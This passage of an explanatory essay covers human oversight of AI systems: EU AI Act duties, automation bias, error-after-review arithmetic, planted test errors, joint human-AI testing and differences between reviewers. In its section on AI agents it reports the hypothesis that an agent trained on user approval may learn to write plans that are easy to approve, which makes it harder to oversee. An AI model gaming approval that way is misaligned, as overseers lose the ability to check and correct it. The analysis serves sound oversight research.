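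A buyer could argue that an unusual base rate is one of the circumstances that affect accuracy. But the provider could reply that a lower base rate leaves the fraud detector's accuracy almost unchanged and reduces only the share of flags that are right. The buyer has a better argument under the clause about interpreting the output, since nobody can interpret a flag without some idea of how common fraud is. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying these articles and could settle the question in them.

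Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret or reject its output, and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats this clause as an attempt to de-bias human oversight. If so, the attempt is modest, because people in Vicente and Matute's experiments copied the AI's mistakes even when they knew it made them.

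The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate.

Under *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", but the article does not specify how to establish that someone is competent. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system records when overseers reject its output, deployers can use the logs to measure how often this happens, but not how often the overseers are right.

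*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Lawmakers reasoned that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular. The change took effect on 27 July 2026. That was a week before regulators were due to start enforcing the duty, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*.

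The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. As of December 2026, the articles on accuracy, oversight and deployers are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring system introduced before 2 December 2027 for years without meeting any of these requirements.

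In the United States, the best-known framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight and for keeping operators proficient. This is closer than the AI Act to a call for evidence about the people involved, but like the Act, the framework sets no catch rate. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that human review is also becoming the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government, including a White House policy framework and several state bills.

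### Arguments over required oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that a legal requirement for human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. The policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the evidence is against this. If he is right, the requirement gives the public false reassurance, and agencies and vendors can adopt faulty algorithms while avoiding responsibility for the harm. He proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works, then submit both to public review.

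Walter (2023) reached a similar conclusion about a draft of the AI Act, recommending human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The final Act has no such condition, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that overseers are there especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and risk management. A provider therefore can't excuse an inaccurate system by pointing to the person who checks it. Green's criticism applies better to the buyer, who may still find that person's presence reassuring.

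Adding a person can also lower accuracy. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one example, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the company did before. If its staff had done the task alone, accuracy would rise by 14 percentage points, but if it had relied on the AI alone, accuracy would fall by four.

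AI agents may make oversight harder still. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People stop paying attention when they approve one request after another, and lose practice at tasks they delegate for long enough. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983, where operators have to handle the rare and difficult cases that automation has left them least prepared for.

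Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired overseer who approves anything fluent teaches the agent to write plans that are easy to approve. The agent then becomes harder to oversee, and careless approvals become more common.

The argument about fatigue and lost practice is stronger than the one about training, which Mitchell and colleagues present only as a possibility. But much of their evidence on agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts. They also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns documents to read, whereas an agent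 takes actions that its user has to authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't prove that they won't adapt.

Article 14 requires a stop button or something similar, which helps only if someone can use it in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that act at superhuman speed or do things nobody can undo. Effective oversight may also cost so much that using an agent is no longer worthwhile.

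Mitchell and colleagues want to improve oversight rather than reduce it. They think someone has to supervise agents as the agents work, because developers cannot test every sequence of actions an agent might take, and a reviewer who sees only the finished work will miss some errors. Even distracted overseers catch some errors, and a person can respond to a situation the developers never considered or listen to someone who objects to a decision.

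Overseers may also do better with help from other people. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on professionals' relationships with colleagues, with developers and with the people their decisions affect. She suggests that an AI system's confident answers may discourage professionals from asking a colleague. Her essay reports no experiment, but a deployer could test the idea by checking whether reviewers who can consult colleagues catch more errors than reviewers who can't.

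### Errors left after review

Whether review helps depends on how many errors it removes and how many it adds. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to approve or refuse 10,000 applications, and 200 of the decisions are wrong. An official reviews all 10,000, corrects 60% of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct decisions. This removes 120 errors but adds 98 (1% of 9,800), so the total falls only from 200 to 178.

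In general, if the AI makes E errors in N cases, and the overseer has a catch rate c and overturns a share w of the correct outputs:

Errors after review = (1 − c) × E + w × (N − E)

With the same official and different AI systems, the results would be:

| AI's errors in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Added by the official | Total after review | Share of the official's reversals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
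| 500 | 300 | 200 | 95 | 295 | 76% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 98 | 178 | 55% |
| 164 | 98 | 66 | 98 | 164 | 50% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 23% |

If the AI makes only 50 errors, review more than doubles that number. Like the fraud detector, the official is now looking for something rare, so most of the decisions the official overturns were correct.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the AI's error rate is above w / (w + c). For this official, that is 0.01 / 0.61, or about 1.6%. If an office switched to a better AI, the AI's error rate could drop below this threshold without the office noticing, because total errors after review would still fall from 178 to 120. Without review, they would have fallen to 50. The official might overturn fewer correct decisions after getting used to the better system, but would have to overturn only about 0.3% of them to keep total errors at 50.

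This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. With the better AI, the official corrects 30 errors and adds about 100, so review is still worthwhile if a corrected error would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as an added one. That could be true if the AI's errors leave people without an income while the official's errors mostly lead to small overpayments. Letting the official's disagreement trigger a second review, instead of reversing the decision, would also limit the damage.

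### Planting known errors

To use the formula, an office needs to know the official's catch rate, which ordinary records rarely contain. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long overseers take and how often they disagree with an agent. If they disagree less often, though, either the AI has improved or the overseers have stopped paying attention. The office can find out which by planting errors itself, because it then knows how many there are to catch.

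Mitchell and colleagues call such errors "canaries". Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The benefits office could take old applications whose correct outcome it knows, attach a wrong AI decision to some of them and mix them into the official's normal work. It would have to make sure these decisions never reached an applicant. The wrong decisions should resemble mistakes the AI has really made, because officials will catch obvious mistakes more easily and appear more careful than they are.

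The office also has to include old applications that the AI decided correctly. Without them, an official who overturned every decision would catch every planted error, and the office couldn't tell that the official would overturn correct decisions too.

A test with few planted errors gives only a rough catch rate. If an official catches 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is:

| Planted errors | Caught | Range for the true catch rate |
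|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 41% to 77% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

With 100 planted errors, the benefits office could not tell whether review reduces its 200 errors to 160 or only to 198. The official would add 98 errors in either case, but would miss 62 at a catch rate of 69% and 100 at a catch rate of 50%. To halve the width of this range of catch rates, the office would need about four times as many planted errors.

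Measuring the share of correct decisions that the official overturns takes an even larger test, because the rate applies to thousands of cases and a small difference in it can add many errors. If the official overturns 10 of 1,000 correct decisions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Over 9,800 correct decisions, that is roughly 50 to 180 added errors. Even if the 60% catch rate were exactly right, total errors after review could be anywhere from about 130 to 260, so the office would not know whether review helps. A test of this size, with 100 wrong and 1,000 correct decisions, would already take about 92 hours at five minutes a case.

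Planting errors also raises the error rate. If the office planted 100 in a batch of 10,000 decisions that already contained 200, the rate would rise from 2% to about 3%. People may catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the test could slightly overstate how well the official usually catches them. Spreading the planted errors over several months would reduce this effect.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on the measure. If managers reward officials only for catching planted errors, officials are safest overturning anything doubtful. An office can discourage this by also counting the decisions they wrongly overturn. Mitchell and colleagues recommend responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

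### Testing people and AI together

Planted errors show how many mistakes overseers miss, but not whether the AI caused them to miss any. To find out, researchers have to compare people who see the AI's output with people who don't, separately for cases the AI handles well and cases it handles badly.

Morey, Rayo and Woods studied nursing students and nurses in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). About 450 students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They saw the cases with four different displays: no AI, a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, notes highlighting relevant vital signs, and the percentage and notes together.

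In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that when the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants who saw them did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. Adding the notes to the percentage made no significant difference, and the notes alone had a similar but weaker effect.

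These percentages compare how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases with AI and without it. A fall of 100% means they no longer distinguished them at all, and a larger fall means they were more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies. Without AI, participants had handled some of these cases easily, so the misleading predictions took away a skill the hospital would have been counting on.

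An average would hide this. Suppose nine in ten predictions were as good as the best and one in ten was as bad as the worst. At the midpoint of each range, participants would do about 43% better overall than without AI (0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108%). A hospital that saw only that figure would buy the system, even though its nurses would no longer recognise an emergency when the AI was most misleading.

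The experiment used only ten cases, so its results for the most misleading predictions depend on very few patients, and a different selection could have produced a larger or smaller effect. Nearly all the participants were students, and only 12 were licensed nurses. That is too few to establish the researchers' claim that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Participants also read records, whereas a nurse on a ward could look at the patient.

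Joint Activity Testing, a method from Morey and colleagues, measures people's performance separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. The benefits office could choose applications of each kind and have some officials judge them alone and others with the AI's decision. If officials working alone got 70% of the applications the AI handled worst right and those with the AI got 40%, the office would know that the display was making its reviewers less accurate on those cases. More training in benefits rules would probably not solve that problem.

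AI Frontiers' article acknowledges that joint tests are slower and more expensive than testing an AI system by itself, and take expertise to design. Its authors developed the method, so they have an interest in promoting it, but their main point doesn't depend on the details of the method. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* quotes the researchers as saying that in such settings, "It's the joint human-machine capabilities that matter", and testing the AI by itself cannot measure those.

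### Differences between reviewers

A catch rate for a whole team can hide large differences between its members. Suppose three officials each review 10,000 decisions, 200 of which are wrong:

| | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 80% | 0.5% | 89 |
| Official B | 60% | 1% | 178 |
| Official C | 40% | 1.5% | 267 |
| Average | 60% | 1% | 178 |

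On average, review reduces errors slightly, but Official A removes more than half of them while Official C adds 67. Training Official C or giving Official C's reviews to someone else would help the office more than warning all three officials about automation bias.

Recent evidence suggests that such differences are common in at least one kind of review, face recognition. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports a study led by David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder, covering nearly 4,000 people and six facial recognition systems. Participants' scores on a standard test of recognising faces varied widely. The highest scorers' judgments of how similar faces were matched the algorithms' much more closely than other participants' judgments did. Agreement with the algorithms sometimes also differed between Black and white faces, but not in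 the same way for every system.

Dobolyi concludes that organisations should measure how good each person is at the task, as they would for an AI model. The study supports this, because an average person may be worse at comparing faces than the system they are supposed to check. But it measured people's agreement with the algorithms, not how many of the algorithms' mistakes they caught. Someone whose judgments are similar to the algorithm's may be accurate in general and still accept the same lookalikes. A police force choosing reviewers should therefore test them on false matches from its own system as well as on a standard test.

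Testing individuals takes more planted errors than testing a team. If five officials share 100 planted errors, each sees only 20, and an official who catches 12 of them could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%. Twenty errors are enough to identify someone who catches almost nothing, but not to rank the five officials.

Differences between reviewers also matter for the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, the pair will still confirm 30%, and paying for a second reviewer adds no protection. Requiring two confirmations also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer independently confirms 90% of those, the pair will confirm 81%. To find out how much the reviewers' mistakes overlap, a deployer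 has to give both of them the same false matches and count how often they make the same mistake.
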